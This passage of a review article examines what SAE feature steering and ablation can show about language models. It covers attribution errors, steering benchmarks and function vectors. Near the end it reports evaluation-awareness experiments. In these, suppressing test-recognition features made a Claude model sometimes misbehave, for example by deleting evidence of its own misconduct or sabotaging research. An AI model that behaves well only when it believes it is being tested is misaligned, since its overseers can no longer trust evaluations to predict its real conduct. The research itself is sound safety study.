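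The *omitted-variable term* arises when the edit separates variables that normally change together. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the state has two coordinates that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first coordinate has a slope of 1, but editing that coordinate alone doesn't change the output. The same term covers edits at token positions that the probe doesn't read.

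The *edit-gradient covariance* is the correlation described earlier between the size of an edit and the model's sensitivity to it. Suppose that on one prompt in ten, a feature's activation is 10 and the output's slope along the feature's decoder direction is 0.5, and that both are 0 on the other prompts. Ablating the feature lowers the output by 0.5 on average, but multiplying the average edit (−1) by the average slope (0.05) gives a predicted drop of only 0.05.

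The errors were large in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Guo and colleagues used tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic, and chose features with a statistical method that ranks them by activation. For a one-unit step, the median attribution was only 2.8–4.6% of the probe's slope, so the probe typically overstated the effect 20- to 35-fold. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were each comparable in size to the slope.

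Gradients predicted effects much better, at least for small edits. When Guo and colleagues steered features by small steps, the median ratio of the measured effect to the predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. The predicted sign was still right for nearly all features when the step was as large as the feature's maximum activation. At five times the maximum, the measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half its size in most cases. The Golden Gate demonstration clamped its feature at ten times the maximum, so gradients at natural states may predict such edits poorly.

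The probe scored worse than guessing on the sign of ablation effects (17–35% correct, against 91–97% for the gradient), partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the final token, so it predicts exactly zero effect for a feature that is active only earlier. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, it predicted little or no effect for about a third of the ablations even though the attribution was not negligible. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem but still overstated effects overall.

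In the "Turkish" example, one gradient calculation closely predicted the effects of both ablations, even though the ablation that had little effect moved the state four times as far as the other.

The choice of method also affects which features researchers would pick. In 28 comparisons, Guo and colleagues measured which feature had the largest steering effect, using a step as large as the feature's maximum activation. The attribution ranked that feature first 16 times, the activation-based method three times, and the size of the probe's slope once. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to find effective ones.

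However, a gradient is specific to a prompt and an output. It can predict that ablating a feature will make "Turkish" more likely after a particular sentence, but it doesn't describe the feature in a way that would apply to other sentences.

### Predicting an effect from a label

A feature's label is supposed to describe the effect of clamping it. Most labels are based on the texts that activate the feature, so they can be used to predict its effect only if features tend to produce in the output what they respond to in the input.

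Arad and colleagues measured these two roles separately. They first multiplied a feature's decoder direction by the model's output weights to find the 20 tokens it most directly favors. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the *output score*, they amplified the feature while the model read "In my experience," and looked at the listed token that then ranked highest. If its probability is *p* and its rank is *r* in a vocabulary of V tokens, the score is

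(1 − r/V)p

minus the same quantity without the edit. Features with a high input score are input features, and those with a high output score are output features. The "primary" feature described earlier had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero, while the "hair" feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

Arad and colleagues then steered Gemma 2 on 50 other prompts and counted how many listed tokens appeared in each text. The average was 0.5–0.6 for all features, but 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random did not significantly change the average. These results suggest that a feature's effect on particular words can carry over from one prompt to many others, even if its changes to the whole vocabulary do not. They aren't independent evidence that the features have the right labels, because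 the same tokens determined both the output score and the count.

A few features scored high on both measures, and these often promoted a related word instead of the expected one. For instance, a feature associated with "contact" made the model repeat "lenses". The model seems to have continued as though "contact" were the previous word.

#### AxBench and its critics

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested labels on a much larger scale. They took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of SAE features at each of four sites in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, then tried to make the model include each concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so it is 0 if any of the three is 0. The benchmark also measures how well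 each method detects a concept, as the probability that it ranks a text containing the concept above one that doesn't.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average states | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |

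The last two rows are the most relevant to whether activations predict effects. Using labeled examples to choose a better detector raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results at least partly to the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

Arad and colleagues reran the test on the 9B model using only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The steering score was 0.546 in one layer and 0.470 in the other, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original study. Their scores were already higher than the original ones before they removed any features, at 0.293 and 0.387, possibly because of different instructions or variation in the judge. Choosing features by output score therefore accounts for only part of the improvement. The filtered averages also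 leave out concepts whose features fell below the cutoff, while the published averages for other methods include them.

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to tags by measuring how often each feature was active in each post, and kept the 50 best matches for each site after removing rare tags and features with very low output scores. With these features and labels, steering scores for several sites were close to AxBench's published score for LoRA, but still below prompting.

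Jørgensen and Hansen didn't rerun LoRA with the new labels, so their comparison with it is not on equal terms. Prompting also scored higher than before, which suggests that the new labels were easier. The comparison between SAE steering and prompting is more informative, since both used the same labels. SAE steering was nearly as good as prompting on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appeared. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each feature, but this probably doesn't explain much of the improvement. Wu and colleagues also chose a strength for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for all.

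The successful edits can be odd. With a feature for alcohol clamped high, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. This answer scored 1.5 out of 2. With a feature for ornithology clamped high, the model said Walt Disney started life as a "mousey-looking bird", but the judge gave the answer 0 on whether it included the concept. Because of errors like this, the benchmark understates the effects of some features.

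Removing the output score from the selection made little difference. Matching activations to human tags was enough to find features that usually had the effect their labels suggested. This seems to conflict with the last row of the AxBench table. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept, however poor the best match was, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches among many features and tags. A label can therefore be a good guide to the effect of a well-matched feature even if it isn't for the average feature. Jørgensen and Hansen's method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

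#### Interpretability and ease of steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared whole SAEs instead of individual features. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored each one for interpretability and, with the AxBench method, for steering. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, so in about 65% of pairs the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering. The correlation was strongest (0.54) for SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and there was no clear correlation for those with 520 or more.

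They then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, the steering score was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 when they selected by output score, and 0.328 with the new measure. Neither measure uses the feature's label. (The researchers kept whichever group of features steered best for each SAE, so the last figure may be somewhat inflated.)

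Wang and colleagues also report that the correlation with interpretability disappears after this selection, and conclude that interpretability is even less related to usefulness among the most effective features. But they measured the correlation with the percentage improvement from selection, not with the final steering score. An SAE that already steers well has less room to improve, so interpretability could still predict how well the selected features steer.

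A feature's decoder direction gives some information about its effect before the model is run. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to steer with each of a set of refusal-related features to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features whose decoder directions were close to those of many other features tended to need less strength, with a rank correlation of up to −0.546 in Gemma 2 9B and a weaker one in Llama 3.1 8B. This closeness could be used to rank features by the strength they needed, but not to predict the strength itself.

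The researchers' explanation is that steering with a feature also pushes the model's state along the directions of neighboring features, which may help cause a refusal. If so, these features are easier to steer with because the edit is less specific to its target. The researchers didn't measure side effects, so they couldn't check whether the easiest features to steer with also cause the most unintended changes.

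### Claims that could turn out to be false

An effect that varies with context is still causal. If ablating a feature makes "France" less likely on eight prompts and more likely on two, the edit caused all ten changes. These results rule out the general claim that the feature promotes "France", but a narrower claim that it does so on a certain kind of prompt might still be true.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that causal claims about features often can't be proved wrong, which makes them unreliable for finding and fixing faults in a model. It gives three reasons. Editing a feature usually affects several behaviors, so the feature's role is unclear. The same edit doesn't reliably have the same effect on similar inputs. And several features can influence the same behavior, with no principled way to decide which is the real mechanism.

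The experiments on logits support their second reason, but they also show that some claims are precise enough to be proven wrong. The claim that a feature always changes the logits in one direction held for only 28 of the nearly 11,000 features in the table. Gradients predicted the wrong sign for the effect of 3–9% of the ablations. Researchers can also test a label such as "alcohol" if they decide in advance which prompts to use and how to score the answers.

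Lee and colleagues ask for a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for success. A claim that leaves these open is hard to refute, as in the dialogue between Sofia and Omar. Someone who says only that a feature "represents France" can blame any missing effect on the prompt or the strength of the edit. But a testable claim may not need a stable causal unit. For example, the claim "On copying prompts, ablating this feature lowers the logit of the word to be copied" allows the feature to affect different words in different contexts, yet one more prompt could still count against it.

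Their third reason is harder to answer by testing one feature at a time. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reports that features similar to the direction a probe uses to detect a concept tend to steer about equally well. So steering successfully with one of them doesn't show that the model normally uses it. Researchers can learn more by ablating the features separately and then together on prompts where all of them are active. If only the joint ablation changes the answer, the features can substitute for one another, and it would be a mistake to credit any single one with the behavior.

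## From changed outputs to claims about model cognition

The claim that ablating a feature lowers a word's logit describes the effect of an edit. Researchers often want to claim more, for example that a model understands French, knows someone is testing it, or is lying. A change in the model's output isn't enough to support these claims about its cognition.

### What a claim about representation adds

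Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, take three criteria for representation from earlier work by Harding. A pattern of activation represents something only if:

- it carries information about that thing,
- it influences the model's behavior in a way that matters for the task, and
- the model can be wrong about the thing.

Training a classifier to detect a concept in the model's state tests only the first criterion. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represents the word.

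Editing a feature tests the second criterion. The change in behavior should fit the hypothesis, and disturbing the model should not be enough to explain it. Ablating a feature active at its natural strength, as with the Lakers feature, meets this standard more easily than clamping one to ten times its maximum, as with the bridge feature.

The third criterion is easy to overlook. Researchers need an independent way to decide when a feature is wrong. For example, the Llama feature labeled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". That activity is a mistake by the model if the feature represents coffee, but not if it represents the letters "coff". Without an independent way to decide, researchers can explain away every mismatch as the model's error, and nothing could refute the label.

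Campbell's doubt about hard interventions on mental states also applies to clamping. As Eberhardt and Scheines report it, someone can make a person believe something, but the belief will still depend on the person's earlier beliefs and experiences. Without that dependence, it is questionable whether the person is still the same subject.

Suppose a feature represents a model's belief that the user is a doctor. Its activation would normally fall if the user mentioned being a patient, but a clamp holds it fixed whatever the user writes. Responding to evidence is arguably part of what makes something a belief, so the clamped feature may no longer be the kind of state the researcher wanted to study. Adding a fixed amount to the activation instead is closer to persuasion, because the prompt still influences the result. But that influence matters little in practice if the added amount is far above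 any natural value.

Campbell's doubt matters when clamping is used to support a claim about what the model believes or intends. Someone who claims only that a later layer reads a certain value can still set that value by force, as an engineer might set a voltage in a circuit.

### Changing a value that later steps use

A researcher who knows how a model should use a value can change it and check whether later steps use the new value correctly. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) designed a task for this purpose in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a list of moves and write down the result after each one.

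Each result has a visible part, with four possible values, and a hidden bit. The visible part depends only on which moves have occurred. The hidden bit also depends on their order, so swapping two moves can flip the bit without changing the visible part. The experiment used two sets of rules, based on the quaternion group (Q₈) and the dihedral group (D₈), which are the two mathematical groups of eight elements in which order matters.

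They edited the residual stream at layer 12, at the token where the model's text shows the current hidden bit. From other examples, they had calculated the average residual stream vector μ(s) for each result *s*. To replace *s* with s̃, which has the same visible part and the opposite bit, they used

h′ = h + P(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

P keeps only the part of the difference within a subspace of at most 16 dimensions that separates the two values of the bit. The text still showed the original bit. The researchers then checked which hidden bit the model predicted after the next move.

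Depending on the visible part, a move either keeps the hidden bit or flips it. If the original bit is 0 and the edit changes it to 1, a model that uses the edited bit should therefore answer as follows:

| Next move | Answer from the original bit, 0 | Answer from the edited bit, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| keeps the bit | 0 | 1 |
| flips the bit | 1 | 0 |

An edit that only made the model more likely to answer 1 would give the right prediction in the first row and the wrong one in the second.

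The model's answer matched the edited bit in 80% of cases with Q₈ and 91% with D₈. When the researchers instead edited a random subspace of the same size, or one orthogonal to the chosen subspace, it matched in about 2%. They then kept the edited bit and swapped the next move for one that should give a different answer. The model's answers fit the move in the prompt more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points with Q₈ and 68 with D₈.

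Another explanation is that the edit carried over a finished answer. The whole list of moves comes before the edited token, so the model's state there could already contain the next result. To test this, the researchers inserted the state from a real run that had reached s̃ but whose next result differed from what the current move should produce. The model gave the current move's result in 80% of cases with Q₈ and 90% with D₈, and the other run's result in the rest. This version of the edit copies a state the model produced naturally, as in an interchange intervention.

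The experiment also separates the first two criteria for representation, carrying information and using it. Shih and colleagues could read the hidden bit perfectly from the edited token in the original Qwen model, a version fine-tuned only on final answers, and a version trained to write every step. This isn't surprising, since the token itself shows the bit. But the edit controlled the next answer only in the version trained to write every step. In the other two, the results were no better than chance.

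On the third criterion, the edit made the model's internal value inconsistent with the moves in its prompt. The model then calculated the next result from that wrong value, as one would expect if it had made the mistake itself.

The results held up in a second model, Mistral 7B, where agreement with the edited bit was 93% and 94%. They were less consistent when Qwen generated the steps itself instead of receiving the correct ones. Agreement after one step was 90% with D₈ but only 66% with Q₈, below the 70% the researchers had set as their threshold for success. These figures include only runs in which the model had made no mistakes before the edit. The final answer still followed the edit in 85% of runs with D₈ and 72% with Q₈.

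Editing one or two dimensions was enough to produce the full effect, so a single direction can sometimes hold a value that the model computes with. The next step can use that value through several attention connections, though. With Q₈, blocking one attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. With D₈, blocking any one connection removed at most 24%, and blocking four removed about 69%.

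This was a small artificial task, and the researchers had trained the model to write down the values they later edited. The result shows that an edit can change the values a model computes with, but not that typical SAE features work this way. Researchers could run a similar test on features. In the prompt about Kobe Bryant, they could replace the California feature's contribution with that of a Texas feature, then ask for the state's capital, its largest city and its governor. If the model uses the feature to represent the state in its computation, this one edit should change all three answers to the correct ones for Texas.

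### Edits much larger than natural changes

Shih and colleagues also studied *function vectors*, which are a common way of steering a model toward a task such as translation but are not SAE features. To make one, researchers give the model prompts with worked examples of the task, find the attention heads whose outputs most help it do the task, and average those outputs. They then add the result to the residual stream.

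The researchers first used a function vector in the Q₈ task, and it produced the intended next result in 64% of new examples, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But the function vector was about 2.2 times as long as the direct edit, the cosine similarity between them was only 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace that held the bit. Someone who compared only the success rates could easily conclude that both edits changed the same internal value.

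They then tested function vectors on two ordinary tasks, changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen and translating from English to Spanish in Llama. For each of 64 new prompts per model, they made one version with correct examples and another with the same answers shuffled among the examples. They tried to restore the right answer in the shuffled version.

The table gives each edit's effect as a share of a reference effect. The reference effect comes from replacing the model's state at the last token with the state from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer.

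| Edit at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| State copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, scaled to natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at its effective strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Other directions, same length | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

"Natural size" is the distance between the model's states on the correct and shuffled prompts. At the strengths that worked, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the median distance in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. So the vectors changed the answers without recreating the state the model normally reaches at that point when it does the task.

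In Llama, the effect was at least specific to the intended vector. In Qwen, three other meaningful directions of the same length, including one from a different task, worked slightly better than the intended vector. Only the random direction had a much weaker effect.

Two more tests make it less likely that the vectors give the model a lasting internal instruction to do the task. When the researchers subtracted the vector back out a few layers later, the task-specific effect disappeared. When they changed which output labels counted as correct, the unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't reverse, and part of it stayed tied to the old label.

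The model may still have an internal state for the task, even though the copied state had little effect. Later layers could still read the shuffled examples at earlier tokens, which may explain why changing one token at one layer did so little. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant state could be elsewhere, spread over several activations, or built in later layers. They also chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how often function vectors behave this way.

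Clamping an SAE feature at a very high value may change a model's output even when setting it to a natural value does nothing. Researchers who clamp a feature far above its maximum should therefore also test it at values the model produces on its own. If only the extreme clamp works, the result is evidence that the feature can be used to control the model, but not evidence about the feature's normal role.

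The factors of 77 and 26 aren't comparable to the Golden Gate clamp's factor of ten, because they compare a whole edit with the whole difference between two prompts, while the clamp's factor compares a feature with its own maximum. The results also don't imply that SAE features have no effect at natural strengths, since the ablations on the Kobe Bryant prompt had an effect.

### Producing French and understanding it

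An edit can stop a model from doing one thing with a concept while leaving its other uses of the concept unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* describes ablating a single feature specific to French in Google's Gemma 3. The model largely stopped producing French, but its comprehension of French and its MMLU score remained intact. The paper concludes that such edits are "shallow, not deep", because they change what the model tends to write without changing its knowledge.

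*Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing one SAE feature at one layer of a Gemma model switched its output from English to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French, with a success rate of up to 90%. This is good evidence that the feature can control which language the model writes, but a change in output alone doesn't show whether the model uses the feature to understand the language.

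The ablation shows that Gemma 3 doesn't need this particular feature to understand French. The paper makes the stronger claim that understanding and production are mechanistically decoupled. This claim would be more convincing if a second ablation harmed comprehension but spared production, because production might be easier to disrupt. The two abilities could also share features that the researchers didn't ablate.

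The error term may also carry some of what the model uses to understand French. For this reason *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), another study of language choice in Gemma 3, treats the following measure as a limit on what an analysis of features can establish:

fidelity = 1 − ‖ĥ − h‖ / ‖h‖

The SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B described earlier would score about 0.6. With an error that large, it is much safer to conclude that the model understands French without this feature than that it does so without any features for French.

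### Matching evidence to claims

Joshi and colleagues use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to describe how claims can go beyond the evidence. It has three levels:

1. **Association:** whether two things occur together.
2. **Intervention:** whether changing one thing changes another.
3. **Counterfactual:** whether, in a particular case that has already happened, a different value would have led to a different outcome.

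Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't by itself support a stronger one. If a classifier can predict from a model's state whether it will refuse a request, the state contains information about refusal. If changing the state changes the refusal rate, the edit influences refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that researchers have found the mechanism for refusal, because other parts of the model might also be able to produce refusals.

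Steering is a separate case. If a model becomes more polite as a researcher adds more of some vector, then the vector can be used to control politeness. It is a stronger claim that the model *represents* politeness with this vector, because that means an internal variable corresponding to the vector carries politeness through the model's own computation. The vector could instead mix several concepts, or work by a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. Evidence for the stronger claim would include the same effect on new kinds of text, little effect on anything else, and results that combine with the model's other computations as expected.

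The table applies this reasoning to the kinds of experiment described so far.

| Evidence | What it supports | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A feature is active on text about X | The model's state contains information about X | The model uses the feature |
| Steering with the feature changes the output | The edit controls this behavior on the tested prompts | The unedited model controls it in the same way |
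| Ablating the feature from its natural value changes an answer | The answer depended on the feature, given the rest of the state | The feature means what its label says |
| Later steps use an edited value as a known rule predicts | The model computes with the value in this task | It does the same in other tasks |

How precise the evidence must be also depends on its purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that to steer a model, researchers may only need to find the group of directions that together represent a concept, while to edit a specific piece of knowledge, they may need to find each direction individually.

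Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Typical examples used "encodes" or "the circuit" for results that showed only the effect of an intervention. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. The figure is only a rough estimate because it depends on how they interpreted ordinary verbs.

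Counterfactual claims are considered especially hard to verify because they require a model of what stays fixed. Language models avoid part of this difficulty. A researcher can run the same prompt again with the same random numbers and a different internal state, so there is a definite answer to what the model would have written if the state had been h′. Choosing h′ is harder, because many different states fit the description "the model didn't realize it was a test", and they could lead to different behavior, just as different ways of setting total cholesterol led to different risks.

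### Suppressing awareness of being tested

AI companies already edit features when they assess a model's safety. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, its test results won't predict how it behaves in real use. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's 2025 report on that model's abilities and risks, describes experiments designed to measure this effect.

The researchers chose ten SAE features and four other vectors that they suspected represented or supported the model's awareness of being tested. Four of the features had become more active over the course of training when the model was given tests of misbehavior. Their labels were "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The other six features had labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". The four vectors came from contrasting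 prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

In each run, they subtracted a positive multiple of one of these vectors from the model's state at every token, which is a parametric intervention on the feature's linear reading. They scaled the SAE edits to the same vector length within each experiment, and chose the strength by trial and error to get the largest visible effects without seriously damaging the model's writing. They also excluded garbled responses.

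The main evaluation had 100 prompts in which the model could secretly do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Without an edit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, and in more than 80% of cases it said that the situation looked like a test. All the edits made it say so less often. Most edits led to misbehavior in 1–5% of cases or none, and the highest rate was 8–9%.

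As a control, the researchers made edits of the same length using ten random SAE features. These edits caused a smaller drop in the model's comments about tests and led to no misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of cases without any edit.

The effect varied between tests:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5, unedited | Sonnet 4.5, awareness suppressed | Sonnet 4, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
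| 100 opportunities for misconduct | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | – |

An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the edits and in some cases misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. In longer simulated conversations, two of the edits increased several kinds of concerning behavior. The strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. The edited model mostly complied with harmful instructions or followed leading scenarios and didn't pursue harmful goals of its own.

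Anthropic concluded that the model's good behavior depends partly on its awareness of being tested. The random-feature control makes it unlikely that an arbitrary perturbation of that length would have caused the misbehavior. A stricter control would use features that are active on the same prompts but unrelated to testing, such as features for office email.

The system card discusses other explanations. In one example, the edited model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. The unedited model usually discusses this when it misbehaves, so the edit may have damaged the model's reasoning somewhat. A vector could also combine awareness of tests with ethical behavior, so that suppressing one suppresses the other. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the texts that activate the features are about ethics, but can't rule it out.

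The labels suggest that a feature for "fake or suspicious content" might also help the model detect fraud or manipulation in the emails it reads. Suppressing it could make the model less likely to detect wrongdoing without changing whether it represents the situation as a test. Pushing against a feature that is already inactive can also activate something else, as happened with Bal's planted features that shared a line. Researchers could examine these explanations by asking the edited model to review the same emails and checking whether it still recognizes fraud.

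It is also unclear whether mentioning the test itself improves the model's behavior, or whether an internal recognition of the test causes both the mention and the good behavior. In the file deletion example, the unedited model refused without mentioning a test, and suppressing one of the vectors still changed its behavior. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness can affect behavior.

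The small size of the effect is also hard to interpret. The researchers suppressed one vector at a time, so the model could still have recognized the test in other ways. It might therefore misbehave more often than the observed 8–9% if it were sure nobody was testing it. The financial crimes result has the same weakness, although the unedited model mentioned a test in only 10% of those cases, so there was less awareness to suppress.

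Researchers can check the method on a model whose behavior outside tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently in evaluations. If suppressing such a model's awareness of being tested makes it act as it does outside tests, that is evidence the edit works as intended. But the result might not carry over to a model that learned to recognize tests in another way.

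Anthropic reported in the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that awareness of tests had so far had only modest effects on behavior. The model may therefore have information about whether it is being tested without using it much.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a different measure. An investigator with access to the model's internal representations reviewed transcripts of simulated conversations, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigator found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. Mythos 5.2 received such scores on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

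These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The post argues that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction. The score can't provide that estimate because, although it is defined causally, it depends on a judgment that an internal state and a choice were connected. Without an edit to the internal state, that judgment is evidence only of association. The 2025 experiments were imperfect, but they measured what happened when researchers changed the model's state.

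### Deception features and reports of experience

Claims about consciousness go furthest beyond what an edit can show. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, studied when models describe themselves as having experiences. They first gave seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models an instruction to focus on their own focus and keep feeding the output back into the input. When the researchers then asked about direct subjective experience, the models reported some in 66–100% of trials. After a prompt about Roman history, a prompt about consciousness as a concept, or no preparation at all, six of the models almost never did. (The exception, Claude 4 Opus, reported experience in every trial even without preparation.)

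These reports could be role-play. To investigate, Berg and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B with SAE features related to deception and role-play, such as "acts of deception and dishonesty" and "tactical deception and misdirection methods". In each trial, they suppressed or amplified two to four randomly chosen features from this group. After the instruction about focus, they asked the model whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment and told it to answer honestly.

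| | Deception features suppressed | Deception features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Said it was conscious (50 trials each) | 96% | 16% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA, 817 questions) | 0.44 | 0.20 |

The researchers argue that if the model's reports of experience were role-play, amplifying the role-play features should have produced more reports. It produced fewer, so they suggest that the model may be role-playing when it *denies* having experiences. They take the TruthfulQA result as a sign that the features affect honesty in general. They state that the findings are not direct evidence of consciousness.

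The edit clearly influenced the answers, but it is less clear that it did so by changing the model's honesty. The main text reports no control with random features of the same strength, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect was specific to deception. The truthfulness scores compare two edited versions of the model. They don't show whether suppression made it more truthful than normal or amplification made it less so. A fall in truthfulness wouldn't be specific to deception features either, because clamping a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini also lowered that model's TruthfulQA score. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, which a model can repeat without being dishonest.

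The argument about role-play also depends on what amplifying these features does. It might make the model more deceptive. But amplifying a feature that is active on text *about* deception could instead make the model more wary of deceiving anyone, and perhaps quicker to deny that it is conscious. The labels don't show which effect occurs. Researchers could test this by giving the model a fact, asking about it, and checking whether amplification makes the model lie.

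Another explanation is that companies train models to deny being conscious, and that suppressing the features weakens this training. Berg and colleagues give three replies:

- The same edits produced no reports of experience after the other prompts.
- They had little or no systematic effect on the model's willingness to write violent, sexual or other content that safety training discourages.
- Prompting the commercial models with ideas about consciousness rarely led to reports of experience, so an association between words isn't enough to explain them.

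The first reply is weaker than it seems. If the instruction about focus leaves the model almost equally likely to claim or deny experience, while the other prompts leave it very likely to deny it, the same edit could change its answer only under the focus instruction. The second reply makes a general weakening of safety training less likely, but a model could learn to deny consciousness separately from learning to refuse violent requests. The third reply concerns the prompts and doesn't explain what the edit did. Berg and colleagues accept that they can't yet rule out some interference with the model's training, and suggest comparing models that haven't had this training.

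The paper also raises the possibility that the model is imitating how people write about their inner lives without internally treating this as role-play. Suppressing role-play features wouldn't stop this imitation, so the reports could continue even if they described nothing real.

The choice between these explanations has practical consequences. Berg and colleagues warn that training models not to report experience could teach them that accurately describing their internal states is wrong, which would make them harder to monitor. But this assumes that the reports are accurate, and here the third criterion for representation is a serious obstacle. Researchers can check a model's TruthfulQA answers against an answer key, but they have no such key for whether Llama is conscious, so they can't tell whether a higher rate of "yes" is more or less accurate.

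Researchers can check simpler reports about internal states by creating the states themselves, so that they know the correct answer. Berg and colleagues cite work by Lindsey in which models could sometimes detect and report a concept that researchers had inserted into their activations. Researchers could suppress the deception features during such a test and include trials with nothing inserted. This would show whether the suppression makes a model's reports about itself more accurate or only more frequent.
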